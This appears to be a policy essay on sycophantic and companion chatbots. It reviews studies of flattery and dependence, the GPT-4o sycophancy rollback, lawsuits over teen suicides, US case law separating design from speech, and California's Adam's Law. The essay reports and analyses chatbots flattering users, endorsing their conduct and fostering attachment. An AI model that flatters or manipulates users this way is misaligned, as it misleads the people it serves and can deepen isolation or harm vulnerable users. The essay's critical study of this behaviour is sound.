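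A duty to report whenever a developer withdraws a public model because of its behaviour would have suited this case much better. This trigger works badly for offensive opinions, but OpenAI recognised the fault within days and published much of what a regulator would want to know. The report could have been mostly facts, such as the dates, the number of users, the change to the rewards and the tests before release. If the update hurt nobody, the report would still have recorded a near miss.

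In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies about sycophantic and delusional output. They asked for independent audits before release, published timelines for responding to such output, and direct notice to users who had received it, much as companies notify customers after a data breach. The letter created no new legal duty, though the attorneys general can sue under consumer protection laws. Their approach would have covered the GPT-4o update whether or not it had injured anyone. Notifying users would be harder than after a data breach, because a company would first have to decide which replies were delusional. A statute requiring such notice could face the same objections as California's demand for reports on misinformation.

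### What agreement does to people

The GPT-4o update was an extreme case of a common tendency. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 11 leading models more than 11,000 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. On requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do much more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where members had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

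Three experiments with 2,405 people followed. In the most realistic one, 800 participants described a quarrel from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. After eight rounds, those with the agreeable chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say they would return to it. In the experiments with imagined quarrels, neither a warm, human-like tone nor being told that an AI had written the advice changed people's judgements, so labelling AI advice would probably not help much.

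These effects are fairly large for a single conversation, but a neutral chatbot would achieve less than the comparison suggests. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that agreed with people to one that disapproved, with no neutral group, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeable chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it every other day for three weeks. People with the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference was a fifth of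 a standard deviation, which researchers conventionally call small. Users of the agreeable chatbot spent just as much time with others, felt no less understood by them, and showed no loss of intellectual humility. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot blamed the other party in a conflict no more than those who talked to a neutral one.

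Sycophancy seems to have real but modest effects on average, which look larger when the comparison is a chatbot that tells people off. The commercial problem is clearer. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbot styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. A developer that trains on such preferences will get more sycophancy unless it corrects for them.

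### From heavy use to dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that many news reports on chatbots and loneliness draw on. Researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to different topics of conversation. The design affected use, with people spending 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot when it had the expressive voice, compared with 4.4 minutes for text.

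Participants who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier at the end, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, and a bad month could make someone both lonelier and more talkative with a chatbot. The trial's randomised results are less alarming. The March 2025 version of the paper reported that people using voice were slightly less lonely and dependent than people using text, after an adjustment for time spent. That adjustment is questionable because voice itself changed how long people stayed. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes the trial as finding no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

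The trial also included few heavy users. The most active participant averaged under 28 minutes a day, and typical dependence scores were close to the bottom of the scale. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that design can cause attachment. The researchers adjusted a model's internal calculations to make it behave more like a friend or more like a tool. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings for a month of short weekday conversations. On scales from 0 to 100, people with the friendlier settings felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were 6 points more interested in having an AI companion in future.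 A moderately friendly setting had the greatest effect, and the typical model released in 2025 was not much less friendly than that.

The friendly versions became less appealing over time. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Some participants grew sadder about each parting while enjoying the conversations less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who had a friendly version instead of a cold one. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. These are early signs in a general population, and nobody diagnosed an addiction.

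Kirk and colleagues also randomly switched the chatbot's memory on or off. People noticed the memory, and it made the chatbot seem a little more like a friend and a little more conscious, but it had very little other effect. Memory was not the most dangerous feature in this trial, though a month of short chats gives a chatbot less to remember than years of personal conversations would.

### From dependence to injury

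The evidence is weakest at this last step. In the same trial, the friendly versions had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations either way. People felt slightly better right after a conversation, but this didn't lead to better health over the month.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. The groups did not differ overall in loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. The trial was small and could have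 missed modest effects, and the researchers paid people to use an app they had not sought out.

People who do seek out AI companions look worse off. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who kept up intense use spent less time with other people in person and reported lower wellbeing. The links were weak, and almost two-thirds of the original group did not answer the second survey. The researchers also measured time with others and wellbeing in the same survey, so they can't tell which came first. Unhappy people may withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot.

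*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) summarises research finding that chatbots built for clinical use have reduced depression and distress, although their long-term effects remain uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on AI companions mixed, with some studies finding less loneliness, some more, and some no measurable effect.

Averages can hide serious injuries to a few people, and trials that screen and monitor volunteers are unlikely to include anyone in crisis. Most of what the public knows about such cases comes from lawsuits and news reports. Sewell Setzer's mother alleges that Character.AI's design contributed to her son's death. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a 14-year-old Character.AI user's suicide among its 1,331 incidents and attributes it mainly to overreliance or misleading human-like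 design. But the researchers worked from public reports and warn that their categories record associations, not causes. Such cases justify investigation but can't establish how often a design injures people.

A regulator could itself harm users by ordering a company to remove a persona overnight, and the most dependent users would probably suffer most. Users reported something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play, and *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes people who became distressed when a companion stopped giving them the attention they were used to.

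Ambrose (2026), of the technology think tank ITIF, advises lawmakers in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* not to promote an "addiction" narrative, regulate time limits or scapegoat sycophancy. Ambrose prefers parental controls and narrower safeguards. The trials support the advice on addiction, because none of them shows that ordinary users become addicted. The advice on sycophancy is weaker, because randomised experiments have found that sycophancy changes how people judge their own conduct, and parents who can limit when a child uses an app still cannot inspect the rewards used to train it.

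### How an auditor could test a design

Most safety tests give a model one prompt and score one reply. That can catch a recipe for poison, but it is a poor way to find harm that builds up over many replies. Suppose a man complains about a different friend each week, and the chatbot tells him each time that he deserves better. Each reply could be reasonable, since the chatbot has heard only his side. After ten weeks he has dropped ten friends, and an auditor who scored the replies separately would have passed every reply. Jiao and colleagues make the same point about the Character.AI case, where no single message had to cross a safety threshold for the conversation as a whole to end in harm.

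An auditor can look for such patterns with long simulated conversations. A second model plays the man with the ten friends, returning to the same account every day for several simulated weeks with memory switched on. The auditor repeats this many times and records how often the chatbot suggests talking to a friend, whether it agrees more as the weeks pass, and what it does when the user tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues tested short exchanges, but their results show that the method can detect differences between apps. Because the user is simulated, the method measures the chatbot's behavior and not whether it harms anyone.

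Sycophancy needs its own test, because agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. The auditor could have both people in a quarrel describe it to the chatbot in separate conversations. If the chatbot tells each of them that the other is entirely to blame, it has misled at least one. The auditor doesn't have to decide which, so the result doesn't depend on the government's opinion about good behaviour. Human raters can also help. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes a questionnaire that separated highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones by 2.3 standard deviations. The gap between two commercial products would usually be much smaller.

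An auditor has to compare versions with a feature on and off to learn how it affects people. Companies already run such comparisons before many launches, but they often run them for a short time and judge success by approval or use. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the appeal of a friendly chatbot faded, which suggests that a one-day test would overstate how much people like it, so a useful comparison has to run for weeks. Turning a suspect feature off for some existing users is also safer than turning it on for new ones.

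Auditors should look beyond average use, because a small change in the average can hide a large increase in heavy use. Suppose a company sends notifications to 100,000 people and withholds them from another 100,000. Average use is 22 minutes a day with notifications and 20 without, but 1,600 people in the first group use the app for more than four hours a day, compared with 1,000 in the second. An auditor would then check for dependence by asking heavy users about sleep, friendships and failed attempts to cut down. The company can identify heavy users from its usage data, but it can't tell from that data whether they are dependent or using the app for another reason, such as work.

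Internal records can also show what a company was trying to increase. An auditor could ask which numbers the product team had to improve, what rewards the developers used in training, and what objections employees raised before a launch. These records already exist, so the company would not have to write an opinion about its own product. Before the GPT-4o update reached the public, they would have shown that training used a new reward based on users' clicks, that testers thought something was off, and that the company had no test for sycophancy.

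## How American courts separate design from speech

Auditors can examine notification logs and training records only if a law makes the company hand them over, and American companies may challenge such a law as a restriction on speech. Supporters of design rules think these rules can avoid such challenges. They argue that lawmakers can describe a feature, such as an endless feed, without mentioning any message, and that the feature harms people whatever messages it carries. A rule on the feature would then be content-neutral, or a product rule like one on car brakes.

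### Is a feature separate from its message?

Lawmakers can describe some features without mentioning a message, as in a ban on notifications after midnight. Other features are harder to separate from what they communicate. The number of likes under a post gives the reader information, even though it looks like part of the interface. Someone has to read a notification to know whether a ban on "manipulative" notifications applies to it.

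Whether a feature does harm depends partly on the content it carries. Few teenagers would scroll until three in the morning through content that bored them. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a chatbot answered users' goodbyes with either a polite farewell or a hint that it had more to tell them. People stayed about six times as long after the hint, although only the words differed.

But a state can defend a rule with the weaker claim that its reason for the rule does not depend on the message. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld New York City's control of the volume at concerts in Central Park. Some songs surely bothered the neighbours more than others, but the city wanted less noise whatever the band was singing. If the state's reason does depend on the message, a law that looks neutral still counts as content-based, as Smith repeated in a 2026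 opinion.

Even a content-neutral rule has to pass intermediate scrutiny if it restricts speech. Calling an app a product affects which rules on injury apply, but it doesn't remove the constitutional question, because the Supreme Court has applied the First Amendment to damages awards as well as to statutes since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964).

### California's addictive-feeds law

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, defines an "addictive feed" as one that selects or ranks media from other users based on information about the viewer. A service may not show a child such a feed without a parent's consent. The law also sets default settings for children's accounts, which parents can change. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and X, sued to block the law. In September 2025 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled on the request in an opinion by Judge Ryan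 Nelson.

| Requirement | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No personalised feeds for children without a parent's consent | Left standing | Too little evidence about how the feeds work |
| Like counts hidden by default | Blocked | Content-based; failed strict scrutiny |
| Private accounts by default | Left standing | Content-neutral; passed intermediate scrutiny |
| Age checks from January 2027 | Undecided | California had not yet written the detailed rules |
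| No notifications at night or in school hours | Already blocked | California did not appeal |
| Yearly figures on child users | Already blocked | California did not appeal |

Nelson reasoned that the rule let a platform show a child a post, and presumably say that other people had reacted to it, but not say how many. Whether the rule applied therefore depended on what the platform was communicating. He held that California had less restrictive options, such as the voluntary filters the court had suggested in its 2024 ruling on risk reports.

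This is a demanding reading of the First Amendment. The rule applied equally to like counts on cat videos and on campaign speeches, and the trial judge, Edward Davila, had thought it valid. If later courts follow Nelson, a ban on showing chatbot users how many days in a row they have logged in would probably be content-based too.

The private-account default fared better because it limits who can see and respond to a child's posts, whatever they contain. Nelson accepted that children would have less reason to shape their habits around the approval of a worldwide audience. Children could still talk to strangers on other services, but intermediate scrutiny does not require a perfect fit.

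The panel did not decide whether personalised feeds are speech. Nelson thought an algorithm is more likely to be expressive if it carries out human editors' directions or promotes the platform's own message. An algorithm that only gives users what their behaviour suggests they want probably isn't expressive.

SB 976 concerns media that users generate or share, so it would not cover most chatbot replies. But the same distinction between responding to users and giving editorial direction could matter in a case about chatbots. When OpenAI rewarded its model for thumbs-up ratings, it was responding to users, while a developer's written principles for its model look more like editorial direction. A company could therefore have less First Amendment protection for flattery that its training produced by accident than for flattery it chose deliberately.

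The blocked reporting duty shows that a state writing incident or audit laws has to explain what good the required disclosures will do, even when they are factual. The number of children using a service is a plain fact about a business, but Davila saw no reason to think that publishing it would reduce children's use of social media.

### Why a failed facial challenge settles little

In an as-applied challenge, a company argues that a law is unconstitutional when the state enforces it against that company. In a facial challenge, the company attacks the law as a whole. To win a facial challenge under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it must first establish everything the law covers, then show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones.

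Suppose a law covers 1,000 online services and violates the rights of 50 of them. Each of the 50 could win an as-applied challenge, but a facial challenge would fail because the law is valid for the other 950. It would also fail if the court had no evidence of how those 950 services work, because the challenger has the burden of proof.

NetChoice ran into this problem when it challenged SB 976's rules on feeds. It has more than 100 members but named only six platforms that it thought the law covered, and it gave evidence of how only three of them worked. Nelson wondered whether the law also reached ESPN, Airbnb and chess.com. He acknowledged that current doctrine might make the required showing unrealistic. NetChoice's as-applied challenge on behalf of its members failed for a related reason. Each member's algorithm is different, so the court would need to hear from the companies.

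A court can decide a facial challenge without such a survey if a rule raises the same issue for every service it covers. Every covered service had to hide the number of likes in the same way, so the panel could block that rule for all of them.

The Ninth Circuit found NetChoice's evidence insufficient to block California's limits on feeds before trial, but it did not uphold the limits. A single company could still sue in its own name, explain how its feed works and win.

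### The Design Code and the problem of vague harms

On March 12, 2026, Smith's panel ruled again on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, the law whose mandatory risk reports it had blocked in 2024. The trial judge, Beth Labson Freeman, had since blocked the whole law. She thought its coverage was content-based, because it applied to online services that children were likely to use, and a company might have to examine its content to tell whether the law covered it.

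Smith disagreed. The law lists six signs that children are likely to use a service, and any one of them is enough to bring the service under the law. Some concern content, such as cartoons or advertisements aimed at children, but others require only figures on the audience. A ticket seller or a payment app could fall under the law because many of its customers were children, without anyone assessing what it published. NetChoice had not shown how many services the law covered under each sign, so its facial challenge to the law's coverage failed. The panel did not decide whether the signs that concern content were constitutional.

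The panel also lifted the block on a duty to estimate users' ages, but it kept two sets of design rules blocked. One restricted what companies could do with children's personal data. The other prohibited "dark patterns" (interfaces that substantially impair a user's ability to choose) that led children to give up privacy or do something "materially detrimental" to their health or well-being.

Freeman had found that NetChoice's free-speech challenges to these rules would probably fail. She still blocked them because they were too vague, and Smith agreed. The Constitution requires a law to give fair notice of what it forbids. California offered clear examples of detriment, such as using a child's data to connect the child with an abuser. Smith called those extreme and asked about sleep loss, distraction and hurt feelings. A company with millions of young users could not know in advance which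 of these would count, and one child's reaction might put it in breach.

California also relied on the phrase "best interests of children", which its family courts use every day. But a family judge hears evidence about one child before deciding where that child should live. Under the Design Code, companies had to apply the phrase to every child who might use a service, before any child had used it.

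The term "addictive feed" in SB 976 survived a similar challenge, even though "addictive" is at least as loaded as "detrimental". The statute defined the term by how the feed selects posts, so a company did not have to decide what addiction is. An audit law could use the same method by requiring auditors to record, for example, how many messages an app sent between midnight and 6 a.m. If it instead required them to find features that were bad for children's well-being, it would be open to the objection that succeeded against the Design Code.

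### *Garcia* and the chatbot as a product

An injured person can also challenge a design by suing under existing product liability law. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care. Courts have traditionally applied this law to physical goods and not to services or ideas. The publisher of the mushroom encyclopedia escaped liability because only the printed book counted as a product, not the advice in it.

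Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, made product liability claims against Character.AI and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the suit proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. The alleged defects included having no age checks and no way to report problems. Conway accepted that the alleged harm came from the conversations, but reasoned that the defects had made those conversations possible.

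The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), calls the division between design and speech nonsensical. He argues that designing an app is itself a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss a defect in an app without discussing what the app does. He also cites a ruling from Illinois in *Angelilli v. Activision*, where parents claimed that the game platform Roblox had addicted children. The judge thought that "addictive" was another way of saying the game was good at drawing players in, and that speech does not lose protection because it has a strong effect.

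A reasonable reply on causation is that a missing safeguard can be the defect even when another part of the product does the harm. A saw's blade does the cutting, but the defect can be the missing guard. Likewise, a chatbot's words could do the damage while the missing age check was what made the product unsafe for a 14-year-old. The comparison is incomplete because the Constitution protects speech, which a saw does not involve. Ordering Character.AI to change its characters' personalities would be much closer to regulating expression than ordering an age check.

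Goldman's third objection has weakened since he wrote. He argued that an app could not be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment forbade the government to require them. A month later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography websites to verify visitors' ages. The First Amendment therefore no longer bars all mandatory age checks, but the ruling concerned material that is obscene for minors, so it does not show that the government could require age checks for every chatbot.

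Conway declined "at this stage" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker, based on the allegation that it had supplied technology for the app. Goldman warns that this theory could make any developer that licenses out its model liable for other companies' apps.

No higher court will review these rulings. In July 2025 Conway refused to allow an early appeal, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Six months later the companies agreed to settle this suit and others like it, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's suit, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. *Garcia* is therefore one trial judge's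 ruling on a complaint whose facts she had to assume were true. Other judges may find it persuasive but don't have to follow it.

### How a design claim changes a lawsuit

The hypothetical woman with type 1 diabetes, who stopped taking insulin after her assistant app encouraged her to, could sue over the app's reply or the design that produced it.

| | Suit over the reply | Suit over the design |
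|---|---|---|
| Alleged fault | False advice that a diet could replace insulin | Training on approval ratings, with no test for excessive agreement |
| Main evidence | The transcript | Training records, test results and notification logs |
| Likely defences | Free speech; warnings against relying on the app | The words caused the injury; the app is a service |
| What the maker would have to change | Answers about insulin | How it trains and tests the model |

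The design claim gives her lawyers access to better evidence about the company, and it could lead to changes that help users with other illnesses. But she would still need to show the jury the transcript of what the app wrote, because notifications and approval ratings did not put her in hospital by themselves.

Design claims became common because of Section 230, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of something a user posted. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) showed that a design claim can avoid this restriction. Parents sued Snap after their sons died in a car that had been travelling at more than 110 miles an hour. Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo, and the parents said it encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed because Snap could have removed the filter without monitoring or deleting anyone's posts.

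Feeds are harder to separate from posts than a speed filter is. In 2023 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits over social media addiction, went through the alleged defects one at a time. She allowed claims about poor parental controls and the lack of tools for people to limit their own use. But she held that Section 230 barred claims about endless feeds and the lack of default time limits, because fixing those would change how the platforms published other people's posts.

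Courts also disagree about recommendation algorithms. Quinn Emanuel contrasts two cases. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court let a family sue over dangerous videos that TikTok had recommended to a child, because the recommendations could count as TikTok's own product. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court held that Section 230 protected recommendations as editorial choices.

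Under *Anderson*, a platform that claims its recommendations as its own speech strengthens its First Amendment defence but weakens its Section 230 defence, which depends on the content having come from someone else. Chatbot companies have an even harder time arguing that the content came from someone else, since their own models write the replies. OpenAI nevertheless invoked Section 230 against the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, according to Lawler (2025), in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites 'misuse' of ChatGPT*.

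### The social media verdicts of 2026

The best-known test of a design claim began in a California state court. In 2023 the judge ruled that social media platforms were not "products" under product liability law. She still let young users sue for negligence, which required them to prove that the companies had been careless. In November 2025 the companies lost another attempt to end the cases under Section 230 (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

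The first trial concerned a 20-year-old woman, Kaley G.M., who said Instagram and YouTube had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers compared the apps to a "digital casino" and blamed endless scrolling, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). On March 25, 2026, the jury found both companies liable. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, Good Morning America reported. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a separate child safety case, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*.

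Meta then asked the Los Angeles judge to throw out the verdict. It argued that Kaley had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platform, as Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports. The argument has some force against a claim about endless scrolling, since people scroll to see posts, but less against a claim about beauty filters, which the company itself builds. The judge rejected the request in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and Meta appealed in July.

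The jury's verdict shows that a design claim can win at trial, but it creates no precedent, and jurors do not have to explain which feature persuaded them. The appeal could do more to establish how far Section 230 and the First Amendment limit such claims.

### Later chatbot cases

Courts have said little about chatbot design, given the number of lawsuits. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that California has combined a group of suits over GPT-4o before one court in San Francisco. In those proceedings, OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a "software based service". In the National Law Review's view, this description would decide the product liability claims if the court accepted it. Negligence claims could survive, as they did against the social media companies.

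In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit that accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT in a way that fed a mentally ill man's delusions before a murder-suicide. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* shows that he decided only whether the case could run alongside a similar one in state court, not whether the design was defective or the output was speech.

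A Florida case may produce a more useful ruling. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. Her case depends heavily on what ChatGPT told the gunman, so separating the product's design from its speech will be hard.

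### Are design rules disguised speech rules?

Daphne Keller, who writes about platform law at Stanford, argues in *Regulating platform risk and design* that lawmakers often use words such as "design", "systems" and "risk mitigation" when they want platforms to remove speech that is offensive but legal. A legislature that cannot ban violent videos might order platforms to "mitigate the risk" of children seeing them. Platforms would then remove the videos, and the legislature could say it had regulated only a system.

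Keller asked a version of ChatGPT what content the proposed federal Kids Online Safety Act would require a platform to keep from children. It listed nine categories, including violence and cyberbullying. The chatbot's answer is poor evidence of what the bill means, but her better point is that a compliance department might interpret the bill the same way and remove lawful posts to be safe.

Her objection applies mainly to broad duties to reduce harm. She accepts that privacy, security and competition laws can regulate design without restricting speech, and that a law can set procedures for handling complaints about posts. SB 976's private-account default is closer to the laws she accepts than to those she criticizes, because a platform can comply without removing any posts. Her essay is also about platforms, where removing a post silences its author. A rule on chatbots doesn't silence an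 outside author, although users may lose answers they wanted.

SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* defends design lawsuits on different grounds, citing the principle in California product liability cases that manufacturers should bear the cost of injuries because they can anticipate dangers and their customers often can't protect themselves. This is a good reason to make companies pay for careless design, but it does not answer Keller. A company that fears a $6 million verdict has as much reason to delete lawful posts as one that fears a regulator. Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), written by a fierce critic of Meta, likewise warns supporters of the verdicts to consider what they are endorsing.

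### Enforcing a rule without reading the messages

A legislator who wants to avoid disguised speech rules can start by asking whether an inspector could enforce a proposed rule without reading anyone's messages. If so, officials have less opportunity to punish opinions they dislike.

The question helps with drafting but does not predict every ruling. An inspector could check without reading any posts whether an app hides like counts, but the Ninth Circuit held that the like-count rule was content-based. A rule can also be content-neutral even if checking compliance requires some reading, and Nelson relied on *City of Austin*, a ruling about signs, to uphold SB 976's exemption for shopping and review sites.

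Four possible rules for chatbots show how the question works.

| Rule | What an inspector would check | Must someone read messages? |
|---|---|---|
| A child's access ends after two hours a day | Login records | No |
| No notifications between midnight and six | Times at which the app sent them | No |
| The app deletes its memory of a conversation after 30 days | Storage systems and test accounts | No |
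| No flattery | The chatbot's replies | Yes |

A time limit is easy to enforce but blunt. It would cut off a child finishing an essay, or one describing suicidal thoughts. If the legislature exempted schoolwork and emergencies, someone would have to read conversations to apply the exemptions, and the rule would start to depend on content. The limit would also restrict much lawful speech. A state would struggle to defend a two-hour limit on reading newspapers, and a court that considered chatbot output protected might treat a chatbot limit the same way. A default that parents could change would be easier to defend. A reminder to take a break would not cut anyone off, but it would make the company deliver the state's message, which raises a compelled-speech problem.

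The notification ban also depends only on the time of day, yet SB 976's version failed. Davila objected that it left apps outside the law free to send the same alerts, so a sports website could tell a child about a match at night while Facebook could not. A legislature could extend the ban to every app, but that would also stop news alerts. In the federal cases, Gonzalez Rogers went further and held that the First Amendment barred claims about how often platforms sent their own notifications, because the platforms could fix the problem only by changing when and how much they communicated. The safest version would probably turn overnight notifications off by default and let the user or a parent turn them back on.

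A memory limit has the advantage of resembling a privacy law, and a fixed period of 30 days would avoid the vagueness that defeated the Design Code's limits on personal data. The limit would not be neutral if it applied only to "emotional" conversations, because someone would have to classify them. Privacy rules can also raise free-speech problems. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of pharmacy records for marketing, partly because it singled out marketers and their message. A memory limit should therefore apply regardless of how the company uses the memory. The state would also need evidence that memory does harm, but the trial by Kirk and colleagues found that memory had very little effect over a month.

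Enforcing a ban on AI flattery would require judging the content of what a system says. An inspector would have to read a reply such as "your business plan is brilliant" and decide whether the plan deserved the praise. The ban might even be viewpoint-based, since it would penalise excessive praise but not excessive criticism. It would also be vague, because people disagree about where encouragement becomes flattery.

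A legislature could instead forbid developers to train models on users' approval ratings. An inspector could enforce the ban by checking training records, without reading any conversations. But if the state adopted the ban only because it disliked agreeable replies, a court could still treat the ban as content-based. The ban would also stop developers from using ratings to find rude or useless replies. Requiring developers only to disclose that they use such ratings would not restrict training.

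## What California's Adam's Law requires operators to assess, audit and report

California's SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, names the harms that chatbot companies must assess, requires outside audits and sets up two channels for complaints. For chatbots that children use, it also sets time and memory limits and bans notifications and flattery. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 10, 2026.

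California's Adam's Law applies to anyone who offers a companion chatbot in the state, whom it calls an operator. Eichen and Leong (2026), in the paper *Adam's Law*, expect it to cover some general assistants too, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how its maker markets it. Operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. App operators will usually get the age from a signal sent by the phone's operating system. Website operators will have to follow rules that the attorney general is still finishing, and the draft doesn't let them rely on asking users their age. An operator that keeps out everyone under 18 is exempt from nearly all the other duties.

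### The four covered harms

The enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters (2026), lists four harms that count if a child's use of a companion chatbot causes them, and it narrows each one with a qualifier.

| Harm | Qualifier | A case it would probably exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or financial | Reasonably foreseeable | A reaction to a recipe, when the child never mentioned an allergy |
| Psychological or emotional | Severe, and reasonably foreseeable in "a reasonable child" | A bad mood after an argument with the chatbot |
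| Intrusion on privacy | Highly offensive, and against a right protected by law | The app remembering a favourite band |
| Discrimination | Adverse and unlawful | A rude remark about girls that costs nobody an opportunity |

Physical harm doesn't have to be severe, and one injured child is enough, so these categories are far broader than catastrophic risk.

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce accepted that three of the harms follow familiar legal standards. It objected to the psychological one, calling it nearly impossible to interpret because children differ so much in development and resilience. The objection has some force, since the law doesn't specify whether the reasonable child is eight or 17. But the phrase "reasonable child" also protects companies from having to answer for one unusually sensitive child's reaction. Liability for such reactions was one of the problems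 that made California's Design Code too vague. The drawback is that a chatbot may do the most damage to children who are already in distress, and a company could argue that a reasonable child would have been fine.

Legislators kept the wording but changed the test of causation, from harm "proximately caused" by the chatbot to harm "caused" by the child's use of it. Proximate cause is a legal doctrine that excludes remote consequences, so the final version may be slightly broader.

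### From the risk assessment to the public summary

Most of the duties begin on July 1, 2027. From then on, an operator that admits children must write a risk assessment before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot. An update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users would probably count as a substantial modification. The assessment must summarise the results of any evaluation of each covered harm and describe the methods, including the public benchmarks and research the operator consulted. If the operator used only public benchmarks, it must justify not running other tests.

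The operator must then take and document reasonable measures against the risks it has identified. This favours operators that don't search thoroughly, because they have to mitigate only the risks they find. The stricter draft that the California Senate Judiciary Committee reviewed in April required a yearly assessment of how likely each harm was, how the risks differed between age groups, and what made children vulnerable.

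Operators must publish a child safety policy that explains in general terms how the chatbot is designed to prevent covered harms. They don't have to publish the risk assessment or send it to the state.

An operator already in business must have its first independent audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years. It also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own assessment shows an increased risk to children. Once the auditor delivers a report, the operator has 30 business days to send the attorney general a summary, which a company officer must confirm is accurate. Within 90 days it must post a high-level summary on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause" and must keep it confidential, but may use it for enforcement.

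Until 2032, the audit section doesn't apply to operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year. That probably exempts most apps built purely for companionship, but OpenAI and Google will need audits. Smaller operators must still assess risks and follow the rules on design and content.

The exemption addresses a complaint from the American Innovators Network, which represents startups. The network called the market for qualified AI auditors "thin and expensive" in comments that the Assembly Judiciary Committee quoted in June, and warned of a repeat of Europe's Digital Services Act, under which one audit ends as the next begins. Earlier drafts required an audit every year. Oakland Privacy, which wanted the law to protect adults as well, also asked for a two-year cycle, so the longer interval was not only a concession to industry.

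### What the auditor examines

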